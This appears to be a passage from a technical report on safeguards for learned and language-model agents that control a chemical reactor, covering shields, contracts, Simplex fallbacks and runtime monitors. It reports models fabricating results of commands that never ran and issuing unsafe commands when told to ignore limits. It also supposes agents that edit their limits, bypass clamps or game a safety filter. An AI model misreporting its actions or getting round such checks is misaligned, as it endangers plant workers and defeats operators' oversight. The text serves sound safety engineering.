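Fixed shares leave room unused whenever one agent needs less than its share. A single limiter that receives both agents' requests can instead require that 0.8 times the percentage increase in feed plus 0.9 times the percentage cut in cooling not exceed 10. If the throughput agent raises the feed by its full 10%, the energy agent can still cut the cooling by about 2%, and it can use the rest again when the feed returns to normal. The limiter has to handle requests one at a time, because two that arrive together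 could otherwise claim the same room, as in the race between the agents' messages.

### Contracts between agents

The third rule in the table lets the throughput agent use its full range because the energy agent gives up its own. Computer scientists call this an assume-guarantee contract, in which each agent guarantees something about its own behaviour on the assumption that the others keep their guarantees. Here the reactor stays at or below 158 °C as long as the cooling stays at its normal setting.

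*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a simple example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. The team's reward is highest when the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. If each agent's limit has to be safe whatever the other does, neither may choose 1, and the team loses its best option. If the second agent commits to choosing 0, the first can safely choose 1.

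*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) gives a small example of the opposite mistake. Again, only (1, 1) is unsafe, but each agent's checker sees only that agent's own number. Because 1 is safe unless the other agent also has 1, both checkers allow it, and the agents can reach (1, 1). The engineer who tested the reactor's two agents separately made the same mistake.

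Contracts between agents can fail to guarantee safety if the reasoning is circular. If each of two agents is guaranteed to be safe only when the other is, both could still be unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by putting the agents in a sequence. Each agent may rely only on the guarantees of those before it, so the first must be safe without relying on any other agent.

Adalat and colleagues check all the promises together. They start with every possible state of the system and remove the states in which a promise is broken. They then remove any state from which no set of permitted actions is certain to keep the agents within the remaining states, and repeat this step until no more states can be removed. If the starting state remains, each agent receives a list of permitted actions for every remaining state. Any combination of the actions listed for a state is safe, so the agents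 don't have to negotiate while they run.

Contracts can also greatly reduce computation. Brorholt and colleagues tested theirs on a simulated line of cars, where each must keep a safe distance from the one in front. They tried to calculate one joint safety rule for three cars and stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% of the work done. When they reduced the maximum distance between cars to a quarter of its original value, the joint rule took 78 minutes and the separate rules, linked by a contract, took 3 seconds. A joint rule for the reactor's two valves is one line of arithmetic, but a joint rule for a plant with dozens of linked agents could be too large to compute.

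Adalat and colleagues compared 15 algorithm variants on six simulated tasks. In one task, a runner passes through doors that two other agents hold open by standing on plates, which is possible only because those agents have committed to staying there. For three of the six tasks, no set of separate worst-case limits could satisfy the safety requirement. The experiments measured how much reward the agents kept under the contracts. The safety claim rests on a mathematical proof, which requires a finite model that represents the system exactly for safety purposes. Such a model is much harder to write for a chemical reactor than for a game.

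An equipment fault can violate a contract even if every agent keeps to it. For example, the cooling valve may stick half closed while the energy agent's command stays at the normal setting. The contract should therefore refer to the measured flow of cooling water, and the permitted feed should fall automatically when that flow falls. Software also has to enforce the contract on each agent. If the energy agent cut the cooling by 10% despite the contract, the reactor would again reach 168 °C.

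Assumptions about timing also matter. *VACS* (2026), a scheme for groups of agents that exchange messages, also builds each agent's safeguard on the assumption that the others respect theirs. Its guarantees apply only if the agents act in synchronised rounds, with fixed rules for breaking ties. Adalat and colleagues allow a change of contract only when a task ends and the system resets, but a reactor that runs for months has no such point. If the owner switched from a contract that favours feed to one that favours cooling, the energy agent would have to wait until the feed and the temperature had returned to normal, which could take hours.

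### Contracts with probabilities

These contracts require a kind of proof that nobody can give for a language model's behavior. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes contracts that hold with a stated probability. The position paper divides the checks on an agent into three layers. The user layer compares the agent's plan with its instructions and the rules before the agent acts. The operational layer checks that the agent is approved to act under current conditions. The functional layer checks commands as they go to the equipment, for example with a safety filter.

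If an agent on the example reactor planned to raise the feed by 5%, the user layer would check whether the agent was allowed to change the feed. The operational layer would check whether the cooling water was within the range that engineers have tested, and the functional layer would apply the filter's condition to each command. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can do all of this, because the information becomes available at different times. The argument is convincing on this point, since nobody can tell from a written plan whether the cooling water will be too warm that afternoon.

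If the layers work with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the probability that the whole system is safe is at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2. For three layers that each work 99% of the time, that probability is at least 97%. This bound holds even if the layers' failures are related, so it doesn't need the independence assumption behind the reactor's risk calculation.

However, these layers don't back one another up as protection layers do. Three independent protection layers that each fail 1 time in 100 all fail together 1 time in a million. Here all three layers have to work, so the same failure rates could let through 3 unsafe plans in 100. Common causes make it more likely that a set of protection layers fails, but they would make unsafe plans less likely here. If the three layers always failed together, only 1 plan in 100 would be unsafe.

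The bound is weak for an agent that acts often. If each layer worked 99.99% of the time, the system would be safe at least 99.97% of the time. An agent making ten plans a day could stay within that bound and still produce about one unsafe plan a year, roughly ten times the rate at which the reactor's cooling control fails.

Bensalem and colleagues ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably. Standard statistical methods don't apply because each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones. A new version of the model would also need new estimates. They call their bounds "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates".

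Their claim that three layers are required is narrower than the title suggests. It applies only to systems that meet three conditions, one of which is that someone must approve the plan before execution begins. The framework also covers only a single agent. They consider extending it to several agents the most important next step, since the extended version would have to check the messages agents send one another. For now, the three layers are more useful as a checklist than as a source of numbers for a risk calculation.

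### Rules in code and rules in a prompt

An owner could instruct a language-model agent not to exceed the limits. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares such instructions with checks in ordinary code. The paper's agent, also called APEXA, works at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. It mainly processes measurement data but can also move the facility's motors.

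The researchers wrote 50 scenarios in which the agent should refuse to move anything. Some asked for positions out of range or for moves of more than half a motor's travel. Others gave contradictory commands or told the agent to ignore all limits. They ran the scenarios on a simulated motor controller with four models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), for a total of 200 trials per method.

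When the safety rules were only in the prompt, the agents issued a dangerous command in 15 of the 200 trials. Nine were large single moves, four had targets out of range, one came from an instruction to ignore the rules, and one involved several motors at once. All four models issued at least one. There were no dangerous commands when the rules were in code, which checked the limit switches, the permitted range, and the size, speed and duration of the move before sending any command.

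The zero is less informative than it looks, because code written to block every out-of-range value will block them in every trial. Tripathi and colleagues say the result holds "by construction". The scenarios also included only commands that the system should refuse. A gate that refused everything would have got the same score, so the experiment doesn't show how often the checks block useful moves.

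The 7.5% failure rate for prompts is the more useful result and a strong reason not to rely on a prompt as a barrier, though it comes from a single pass through scenarios designed to cause trouble. APEXA provides little evidence about groups of agents, because the deployed system has a single agent. None of the five checks compares the positions of two motors either, and the reactor's feed and cooling need that kind of check.

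Tripathi and colleagues also found that when a command failed to run, models sometimes described results as if it had. In one case, a model reported a comparison of two calibrations, including file sizes, although nothing had run. On the reactor, an agent might report that it had opened the cooling valve when the command never arrived. APEXA's software checks whether a command ran before it accepts the agent's answer, and makes the agent try again if none did. A plant can similarly check the agent's report against a sensor that measures the valve's position.

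### Testing a plan before it reaches the plant

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate barrier in *From Detection to Action*. When a monitoring program detects a fault, one language-model agent chooses a recovery plan and another turns it into commands or setpoints. These are then run in a simulation of the plant, and fixed rules check the result against interlocks, operating limits and limits on how fast equipment may move. If the proposal fails, the agents get the reasons and try again. After too many failures, a fixed safety policy takes over.

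One of their two test processes was a simulated reactor with a cooling jacket, much like the example reactor. They tested two small models on three faults, running each combination ten times.

| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits weaken the cooling | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Outlet pump weakens | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cooling valve sticks nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
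| Total | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

These figures show how often an agent produced a plan that passed the checks within five retries. A run in which the fixed policy took over counts as a failure, even if the plant stayed safe. The study therefore measures how useful the agents are, not how often the barrier lets a bad plan through. The samples are also small, so even an agent that failed a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of succeeding in all ten runs.

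With the stuck cooling valve, GPT-4.1-mini needed about two retries on average, while none of GPT-4o-mini's retries succeeded. The checks could show the weaker model what was wrong, but that feedback wasn't enough for it to find the answer. Both models are older and cheaper than current ones, so their success rates may be a poor guide to what newer models would achieve.

The second process moved liquid between tanks. When the main pump was failing, GPT-4o-mini always switched on the equipment it needed, but it often switched on the failing pump as well. Vyas and colleagues suggest restricting the agent to the equipment its chosen plan allows, which amounts to adding a permissive.

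Reactor runs averaged less than a minute, which is fast enough for a process as slow as the example reactor. The simulation is a more serious limitation because it can test a plan only against faults that someone has already modelled. The plant in the experiment was also simulated, so the study didn't test what happens when the model doesn't match the real equipment.

An earlier experiment with real equipment shows some of these difficulties. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) asked language models to keep two small laboratory heaters at a set average temperature while a fan cooled one of them. One check tested whether a proposal would bring the temperature closer to the target. Another rejected heater powers outside 0 to 0.3 watts.

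On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03, compared with 0.76 for an ordinary control loop. In a simulation that paused while GPT-3.5 was working, its error was 0.62 and the ordinary loop's was 0.21. Both errors were lower in the simulation, but the ordinary loop's fell by a larger factor.

On the real equipment, the model took an average of 34 seconds to decide, and sometimes more than a minute. The heaters kept running on the last command in the meantime, so the model's readings went out of date. Vyas and Mercangöz think this mismatch caused extra retries and made the delays longer. A barrier in this position should recheck each command against fresh readings just before the command takes effect.

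They also compared a language model's temperature forecast with a physics-based calculation. After 30 simulated seconds, the forecast was 3.3 °C too high. In their examples, models ignored heat losses or calculated the whole period in a single step. A simulation check should therefore use equations rather than a language model's estimate.

The two studies differ in what happens when no proposal passes. The heater experiment applied the best available proposal once the retries ran out, which does little harm at 0.3 watts. On a reactor, the check would only delay a rejected proposal, because an agent that kept failing it would eventually have one applied. The 2026 version instead hands control to a fixed policy, which is the right choice for hazardous equipment.

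### What can still get through

Several barriers can fail at once if they rely on the same wrong reading. If the control system's thermometer reads 10 °C low, the filter receives a reading of 150 °C when the reactor is at 160 °C, and allows the temperature to keep rising. The simulation check starts from the same false reading. The clamp and the rate limit don't use any temperature reading, so they can't detect the problem. Only the trip, which has its own thermometer, still responds to the actual temperature. A second thermometer for the filter would help, particularly if the filter used the higher of the two readings.

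A series of permitted commands can also be dangerous. Suppose the example reactor's setpoint has an upper limit but no lower one, and an agent lowers it to 120 °C to save energy. As a rule of thumb, the reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C, so the reaction now runs at about an eighth of its normal speed and unreacted feed builds up in the vessel. When the agent returns the setpoint to 150 °C, the accumulated feed reacts along with the incoming feed.

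Without cooling, an hour's worth of unreacted feed can warm the reactor by 30 °C. The trip closes the feed valve but doesn't remove this feed, so it no longer brings the reactor to a safe state. No command exceeded its limit, and a simulation check would not detect the danger unless it tracked the unreacted feed. A permissive that stops the feed below, say, 145 °C would prevent the build-up. To find such sequences of commands, engineers have to consider how earlier commands still affect the process.

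An agent with broad write access may also be able to change the limits themselves, such as a clamp at 152 °C, because they are numbers stored in a computer. The owner should store limits where the agents' accounts can't write, and require a person to approve changes at the plant. The agents must also have no route to the valve that bypasses the limits. APEXA's checks work because they are in the program that sends the motor commands, so the model can't bypass them. On a plant, an agent that sends setpoints through a clamp might also have access to an engineering tool that writes directly to the controller.

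Barriers can also affect what an agent learns. Suppose an agent requests 110% feed and the filter passes 103%. If its training data list the feed as 110%, the agent will learn that 110% is safe at that temperature. It may then cause an upset when somebody switches the filter off for maintenance.

If the agent's reward doesn't penalize interventions by the filter, the agent can learn to request the maximum every time and rely on the filter to enforce the limit. The filter then operates constantly as part of the ordinary controls, and a single fault in it can cause an upset. If the reward penalizes each intervention, the agent may learn to avoid the intervention without avoiding the danger. For example, it could lower the temperature and let feed build up, which the filter doesn't detect.

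When several agents share a joint limit, they can compete for the margin it allows. If the limiter grants requests in the order they arrive, the throughput agent can learn to raise the feed early every morning, before the energy agent requests its share. The reactor stays within its limits, but the margin goes to whichever agent requests it first, even when another agent's use of it is worth more.

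These effects follow from how reward-driven learning works. APEXA and the two process-control studies didn't test for them, because their language models weren't being trained on the results. Removing unsafe actions from the agent's options before it chooses, as Adalat and colleagues do, reduces the problem because the agent can't request them. Another option is to stop training the agents before connecting them to the plant. Retraining them later on the plant's records brings the problem back, unless those records include both the command the agent requested and the one that reached the valve.

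## Falling back to a deterministic controller

A limit can reject an agent's command, but something still has to run the reactor afterwards. If a learned controller keeps sending commands that the limits reject, or stops responding, the plant can switch to a fallback controller that is simple enough for engineers to have verified beforehand. The fallback takes over before the trip acts and is meant to keep the reactor running so that the trip doesn't have to shut it down.

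### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed originally to make software upgrades less risky. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory where researchers had found a way to improve yield and quality. The line manager refused to install the new software because an earlier change to the control program had stopped the whole process. With Simplex, the new program could have run the plant while the old one remained available to take over.

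Sha set out the general idea in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. On the example reactor, the advanced controller would be the learned one, and the fallback might be an ordinary temperature loop. A monitor selects which controller operates the cooling valve based on the state of the plant, so the valve still has only one source of commands at any moment.

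*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. The fast program can rearrange the items but can't add, delete or alter any. A short check then tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final output is always correct, even if a person does the first sort instead of the fast program.

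A valve command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether 62% is the right opening. In Sha's solution, the monitor only has to verify that the fallback controller could still recover the plant after the command takes effect.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary one can handle.

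The arrangement depends on the fallback and the monitor, so Sha lists three things to verify about them. Faults in the advanced software must not be able to corrupt them, they must run on time, and they must work correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. If the programs share a computer, a learned model could use up all the processing time and keep the fallback from running, so one suggestion in the 1995 design is to give the fallback higher priority.

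### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the plant within its limits from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) adds that the region must allow for the plant's inertia. It is therefore smaller than the set of states within the limits now.

Suppose the example reactor trips at 170 °C, and its fallback tries to prevent a trip by starting a standby pump and opening the cooling valve fully. The extra cooling takes 8 minutes to take effect. If the reactor keeps warming at 0.5 °C a minute until then, it gains 4 °C, so the recoverable region ends at 166 °C. At 168 °C, the reactor is still below its limit, but the fallback can no longer prevent a trip.

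The monitor must also switch before the edge of the region. If it needs 2 minutes to establish that a rise is real and not sensor noise, the reactor gains another 1 °C. The latest switching temperature is

170 − 0.5 × (2 + 8) = 165 °C

The distributed Simplex paper describes the same method in general terms. The designer shrinks the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how often the monitor checks it.

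A fixed threshold of 165 °C is right only if the temperature rises by 0.5 °C a minute. A reactor at 162 °C and warming by 1 °C a minute would reach 172 °C within the 10 minutes, so it would already be beyond recovery. The monitor could instead add ten times the current rate of rise to the current temperature and switch if the result reached 170 °C. This needs an accurate rate. If two readings taken 2 minutes apart can each be wrong by 0.5 °C, the rate can be wrong by 0.5 °C a minute and the prediction by 5 °C.

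The constant heating rate is also an optimistic assumption. If the reaction rate doubled with every 10 °C rise, the reactor would have to switch by about 157 °C to leave the same 10 minutes.

A fallback that closed the feed valve could wait much longer, because the reaction would die away almost at once. But this would stop production, as a trip does. The size of the recoverable region depends on what the owner will let the fallback do.

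### Runtime assurance

Engineers now treat Simplex as one form of runtime assurance, which checks a system while it operates instead of relying only on proof before it enters service. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the main controller can be a neural network, complex software or a human pilot. Some forms of runtime assurance, like the safety filter described earlier, adjust individual commands, whereas Simplex switches to a different controller.

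Aviation has a standard for this, ASTM F3269, which was first issued for unmanned aircraft as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017). The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems more generally. It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions that are complex or have not been assured in the usual way. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include engineers from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, discuss the reasoning behind the revision. Because F3269 is an aviation standard, it doesn't entitle a chemical company to count its fallback as a protection layer.

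In the example reactor, the fallback would reduce demands on the trip. If a learned controller got into trouble once a year and the fallback recovered the reactor 9 times in 10, the trip would face one demand every 10 years, the same as with the original cooling control. The fallback would not prevent demands caused by problems it cannot fix, such as a burst water main, because switching to a verified controller would not restore the water supply.

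### How far ahead the monitor has to look

The 165 °C threshold comes from a model of the reactor, which leaves out some of the real reactor's behaviour. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured how much such omissions can matter. They built a Simplex controller for a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor predicted where the robot was heading and switched to a fallback if the robot was about to leave the recoverable region. They injected faults such as reversed steering to create emergencies.

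In a simulation based on the same equations as the proof, looking one step ahead was enough, and the largest deviation in 4,000 runs was 0.98 metres. The real robot had to look much further ahead.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Largest deviation on the real robot | Breaches of the 1-metre limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.4 metres | 27 in 48 interventions |
| 0.25 seconds | 2.3 metres | 36 in 58 |
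| 0.5 seconds | 1.1 metres | 3 in 129 |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.7 metres | 0 in 70 |

The proof was correct for its equations, but the equations omitted effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. The researchers chose the longer look-ahead by trial, so the result on the real robot is supported by testing rather than proof. Zero breaches in 70 interventions is compatible with a true breach rate of about 4%.

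They also let a neural network drive the robot around an outdoor track, after training it to imitate a human operator. In three runs, the fallback took over three times, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. The monitor was fast enough, averaging 0.03 milliseconds per decision. Verifying one fallback beforehand took about 100 minutes on a laptop, for a problem with only two state variables: the robot's distance from the path and its heading.

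An error in the model would change the example reactor's switching threshold. If the cooling took 12 minutes to take effect instead of the modelled 8, the reactor would have to switch by 163 °C, and a monitor set to 165 °C would act too late. The owner can find such an error only by timing the fallback on the real reactor, preferably from a temperature low enough that a mistake does no harm.

### Two reactors on one cooling supply

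Suppose the owner has two such reactors on the same cooling-water supply, and each fallback has passed its own test at a threshold of 165 °C. If both take over at once, they compete for water, and the cooling needs 20 minutes to take effect instead of 8. Each reactor then needs 22 minutes in total and gains 11 °C, so it has to switch by 159 °C. If both switched at 165 °C, they would trip after 10 minutes, 12 minutes before the cooling took effect.

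The two reactors are likely to need their fallbacks at the same time, because some problems can affect both. Water pressure may drop for both, or a faulty update may reach both learned controllers on the same day.

A threshold of 159 °C is below the alarm at 160 °C, so the fallback would take over before the operator heard anything. The change of controller therefore needs its own signal. Fallbacks would also happen more often. In the earlier example, disturbances raised the temperature by at least 12 °C twice a year and by at least 20 °C once in 10 years. If the frequency changes by the same factor for every degree, a threshold of 165 °C would cause about two fallbacks in three years, and one of 159 °C about six a year. If the reaction sped up as it warmed, no threshold would work, because the reactor would go from 150 °C to the trip in slightly less than the 22 minutes the fallback needs.

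A fixed order of priority gives better results than equal sharing, provided the first reactor can release the extra water after 8 minutes.

| Arrangement | Time needed | Switch by |
|---|---|---|
| One reactor falls back alone | 2 + 8 = 10 minutes | 165 °C |
| Both fall back and share the water | 2 + 20 = 22 minutes | 159 °C |
| Both fall back; reactor A gets the water first | A: 10 minutes; B: 2 + 8 + 8 = 18 minutes | A: 165 °C; B: 161 °C |

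With priorities, both thresholds are above the alarm again. Both fallbacks must have the same order set in advance, because if each were set to go first, they would be sharing again.

The owner might prefer to use 165 °C most of the time and 159 °C only when both reactors are in difficulty. Jäger and colleagues do something similar with their robot, whose recoverable region depends on how sharply the path bends. Their monitor accounts for only the bends the robot could meet during a recovery. For either reactor, the 165 °C threshold would be safe only if the other reactor couldn't fall back during the next 10 minutes. That can't be guaranteed, because the other reactor's agent may lose contact with its model at any moment.

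The robot also provides some evidence that fallbacks can work separately but fail in combination. It had two fallbacks, one cautious and one faster. With a half-second look-ahead, the robot kept to its limit in all 86 interventions that used only one fallback, but there were 3 breaches in the 43 interventions where the monitor could switch from one to the other during a recovery. If being able to switch made no difference, all three breaches would fall in that group only about 3.5% of the time. The numbers are small, but the researchers traced the breaches to switching directly to the faster fallback.

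### Methods for groups of vehicles and robots

Most research on joint fallback concerns vehicles and robots that might collide. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) assumes that every vehicle may have to fall back at once. Before a command takes effect, the software predicts what would happen if all the vehicles carried out their current commands and then all followed their backups. The backup always brings a vehicle to a stop within a known number of steps, so the prediction only has to run until the vehicles have stopped.

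The same check on the two reactors would simulate both fallbacks drawing on the shared water. If the model included the water supply, the check would find the 159 °C threshold even if nobody had anticipated the conflict. However, the stopping point would be less simple than it is for cars, because the simulation would have to continue until both reactors were cooling and had no dangerous amount of unreacted feed left.

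Backups can also fail. *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the resulting risk of collision. Two agents collide only if they lose their safety margin and their backups then fail to restore it. If ρ is the chance that a given pair loses its margin, and p is the chance that the backups then restore it, the chance of any collision is at most (1 − p) times the sum of ρ over all pairs.

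If ρ is 1% and p is 99%, the limit for two agents is 1 in 10,000. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so the limit rises to 45 in 10,000, or about 1 in 220. If the backups interfered with one another and p fell to 90%, the limit for ten agents would be 4.5%. The formula works even if the pairs aren't independent, but the value of p must hold while all the other agents are falling back too. A value measured with one pair at a time, like the 165 °C threshold for one reactor, could be far too optimistic. The paper notes that backup policies often need agreement in advance when there are several agents.

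*R3R* (2025) allows agents to plan at different times. Each agent always has a committed plan that ends in a safe backup, and it may adopt a new plan only if the new plan is safe given its neighbours' committed plans. In *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025), which covers aircraft flying over cities, each plan likewise consists of a normal route, a backup that the aircraft can follow indefinitely and a time to switch to it.

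For the reactors, this means reserving water. If reactor A's committed fallback needs 60% of the supply, reactor B may operate only in states from which its own fallback works with the remaining 40%. The reservation reduces production somewhat on ordinary days, and it fails if the supply drops, since 60% and 40% of a weaker flow may not be enough for either reactor.

### When only some agents fall back

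Simulating a joint fallback doesn't cover the case where reactor A falls back while reactor B's agent keeps optimising. As A draws more water, B starts to warm, and B's agent opens its own cooling valve to compensate. Both controllers are working as designed, but A loses some of the extra water. If that lengthened A's cooling time from 8 minutes to 14, A would have had to switch to its fallback by 162 °C.

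The same thing can happen on a single reactor. If the energy agent fails and its fallback restores normal cooling, the throughput agent may respond to the lower reactor temperature by raising the feed, which uses up the margin the fallback just created.

Stopping every agent as soon as one falls back would prevent this, but it could turn a minor fault in one unit into a disturbance across the site. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) suggests a narrower rule. It derives each component's switching logic from that component's assumptions about the others. A's fallback might depend on B using no more than half the water. A's monitor would then track B's flow as well as A's temperature, and would switch early if B exceeded that share. B's agent could also receive a lower limit on water and feed while A was recovering, without handing over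 control entirely.

### What the fallback inherits

Engineers usually tune a simple controller around normal conditions, which for the example reactor means 150 °C and normal feed. But a fallback takes over in abnormal conditions, which the agent may have helped cause.

The agent in the earlier example was compensating for deposits in the cooling jacket. If it lost its connection, a fallback that simply restored the normal feed and valve settings would cause an upset by removing that compensation, and the reactor would slowly warm towards its trip temperature. A temperature loop would do better because it responds to the actual temperature, but the cooling valve might already be almost fully open, leaving little room to increase cooling.

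For a language model that only chooses setpoints, the simplest fallback is to keep the last one, as Du and Chan propose. This is safe only if the last setpoint suits whatever happens next. If a supervisor had moved the reactor to 158 °C before its server failed, the reactor would stay 1 °C below the joint threshold. Returning slowly to 150 °C would be a better default.

A controller that starts up without data on the plant's recent state can also cause a jolt. The 1995 Simplex design therefore introduces a new controller in stages. The new controller first receives live data and calculates commands that the system doesn't use. Once its output has settled, the system switches from the old controller to the new one. There is no time for this in an emergency, so a fallback has to run in the background all the time, with its output ready.

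When several controllers must change together, the same design waits until all the new ones have settled, then switches to them all at once. If any switch fails, it restores all the old controllers. That is sensible for a planned upgrade, but in an emergency it could return control of the plant to the agents that caused the trouble. A joint fallback needs a different rule for partial failure, such as closing the feed to any reactor whose fallback didn't start.

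### Handing control back

Control can switch back and forth between the agent and the fallback if the fallback returns it too soon. Suppose the agent lets the reactor warm by 0.1 °C a minute and the fallback cools it at the same rate. If the fallback takes over at 165 °C and hands back at 164 °C, the cycle repeats every 20 minutes, or 72 times a day. If it hands back at 152 °C, a cycle takes more than four hours.

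Engineers call this kind of gap hysteresis. Jäger and colleagues found that the gap's size had no systematic effect on their robot. They attribute this to the symmetrical shape of the robot's recoverable region and expect that other systems may need a gap.

A wider gap only slows the cycle down, because an agent with a lasting fault will keep bringing the reactor back to 165 °C. The owner could require the agent to stay off after, say, a second fallback in one day, until a person has found the cause. For much the same reason, a trip normally stays tripped until someone resets it.

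Two reactors can also disturb each other. If both return to agent control at the same moment, both agents may cut cooling to save energy, and both reactors may then warm up again together. It would be safer to return them one at a time. Because the temperature responds slowly, the second reactor should stay on the deterministic controller for several hours after the first returns, in case the first does not stay steady.

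### When shutdown is not the safe state

If no fallback controller is available, the obvious alternative is to stop the process. This works for the example reactor because closing the feed starves the reaction. But some equipment isn't fail-safe, meaning it can cause harm when a fault stops it. The design by Sha and colleagues includes a separate safety controller for such equipment.

Shutting down a nuclear reactor stops the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay and give off heat. By a common textbook approximation, the heat is still about 1% of full power after an hour. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, that is about 30 megawatts, which the cooling system has to carry away. The safe state is therefore a shut-down reactor with its cooling still running, and maintaining it takes equipment that keeps working for days or longer.

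On an electricity grid, supply has to match demand from moment to moment. Suppose ten power stations can each produce 100 megawatts and each is producing 90. If one disconnects to protect itself, the other nine have to run at full capacity to meet the demand of 900 megawatts. If a second disconnects, the remaining eight can supply only 800, and operators have to cut off some customers quickly or risk losing the whole grid. Disconnecting may be the safe choice for each station's own equipment, but if every station's agent had this fallback and responded to the same disturbance, the stations would all disconnect and cause a blackout.

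Chemical plants fall between these cases. A batch reactor has no feed to shut off, so it needs cooling until the reaction is over. A unit that burns waste gas from neighbouring units can't simply stop while they keep sending gas.

For such equipment, the fallback has to keep something running, so it depends on pumps, power and water. Bensalem and colleagues propose reducing an agent's freedom in steps as conditions worsen. The system might restrict the agent's actions, hand over to a person or move to a "minimal risk condition", the least dangerous state available. On a plant, engineers have to work out that state for each unit beforehand and check that all the units can be in those states at the same time.

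### Manual control as a fallback

Sometimes the only fallback is manual control. At Yokkaichi, ordinary automation had failed to control the two valves, so going back to conventional control presumably means that operators adjust them by hand again. This may be common, because companies have most to gain from learned controllers where simple ones don't work well, and a simple, verified fallback is hardest to build in those same places.

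The loss of manual skill that CISA and its partners warn about comes from lack of practice. Suppose a plant with five crews returns to manual control twice a year. Each crew would do it once every two and a half years on average, and new operators might never have run the process by hand.

Taking over would also be harder than the old routine work, because an AI is most likely to hand over when something unusual has happened. The operator then has to regain an old skill while diagnosing the problem. If several agents hand over together, one operator may have to run units that used to keep several people busy. A company that has cut control-room staff because of AI may no longer have enough people to carry out its fallback plan, however skilled they are.

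The agencies recommend keeping operators competent alongside the AI, and note that involving people in decisions helps to maintain their training. A plant could go further and schedule manual operation, for example one shift a month for each crew in steady conditions, with upsets practised on a simulator. This would give up some of the savings expected from the AI, but it would let the company measure how long a crew needs to take control and how steadily it then runs the plant.

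### What the agencies ask for

In guidance published in December 2025, CISA and its partners call for failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. They advise companies to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as a minimum standard of performance or safety for the AI's output. They also say the AI should be able to fail without disrupting critical operations.

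The agencies treat an AI system's failure as a new failure state of the plant. They want companies to add such states to their existing safety and incident-response procedures, along with how to bypass or replace the AI. They also recommend supplier contracts that specify when AI features can be switched off and give the operator control over this. Without such terms, a company might have a fallback controller but no reliable way to disconnect the AI software that the controller is meant to replace.

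These are recommendations, and the agencies leave the thresholds to each company. To set one for the example reactor, the owner needs to measure the heating rate, the monitor's delay and the time the cooling takes on the real equipment, with every other user of the cooling water falling back at the same time. If two reactors shared cooling water and their 165 °C thresholds were tested separately, each would seem to comply with the guidance, but both would trip the first time they needed their fallbacks together.

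## Hazard analysis, change control and certification

The throughput and energy agents need approval before the owner of the example reactor connects them to its valves. On a hazardous plant, approval normally starts with a team looking for ways the new equipment could cause harm. Engineers then test the equipment and check it against a standard. Once it is running, the company reviews every change before putting it into use. This procedure was developed for valves, pumps and fixed programs, and two learned agents can pass only parts of it.

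### HAZOP, one deviation at a time

The usual hazard analysis in the process industries is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team of engineers and operators divides the plant's drawings into parts, such as the cooling-water line, and agrees what each part should do. The team then combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and temperature. For "no flow" in the cooling-water line, the team identifies a failed pump as a cause, rising temperature as the consequence, and the alarm at 160 °C and the trip at 170 °C as the safeguards. It then decides whether those safeguards are enough.

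For the two agents, the record of the study might contain these entries.

| Part | Deviation | Cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed line | 10% more feed | Throughput agent at its limit | Reactor settles at 158 °C |
| Cooling-water line | 10% less cooling | Energy agent at its limit | Reactor settles at 159 °C |

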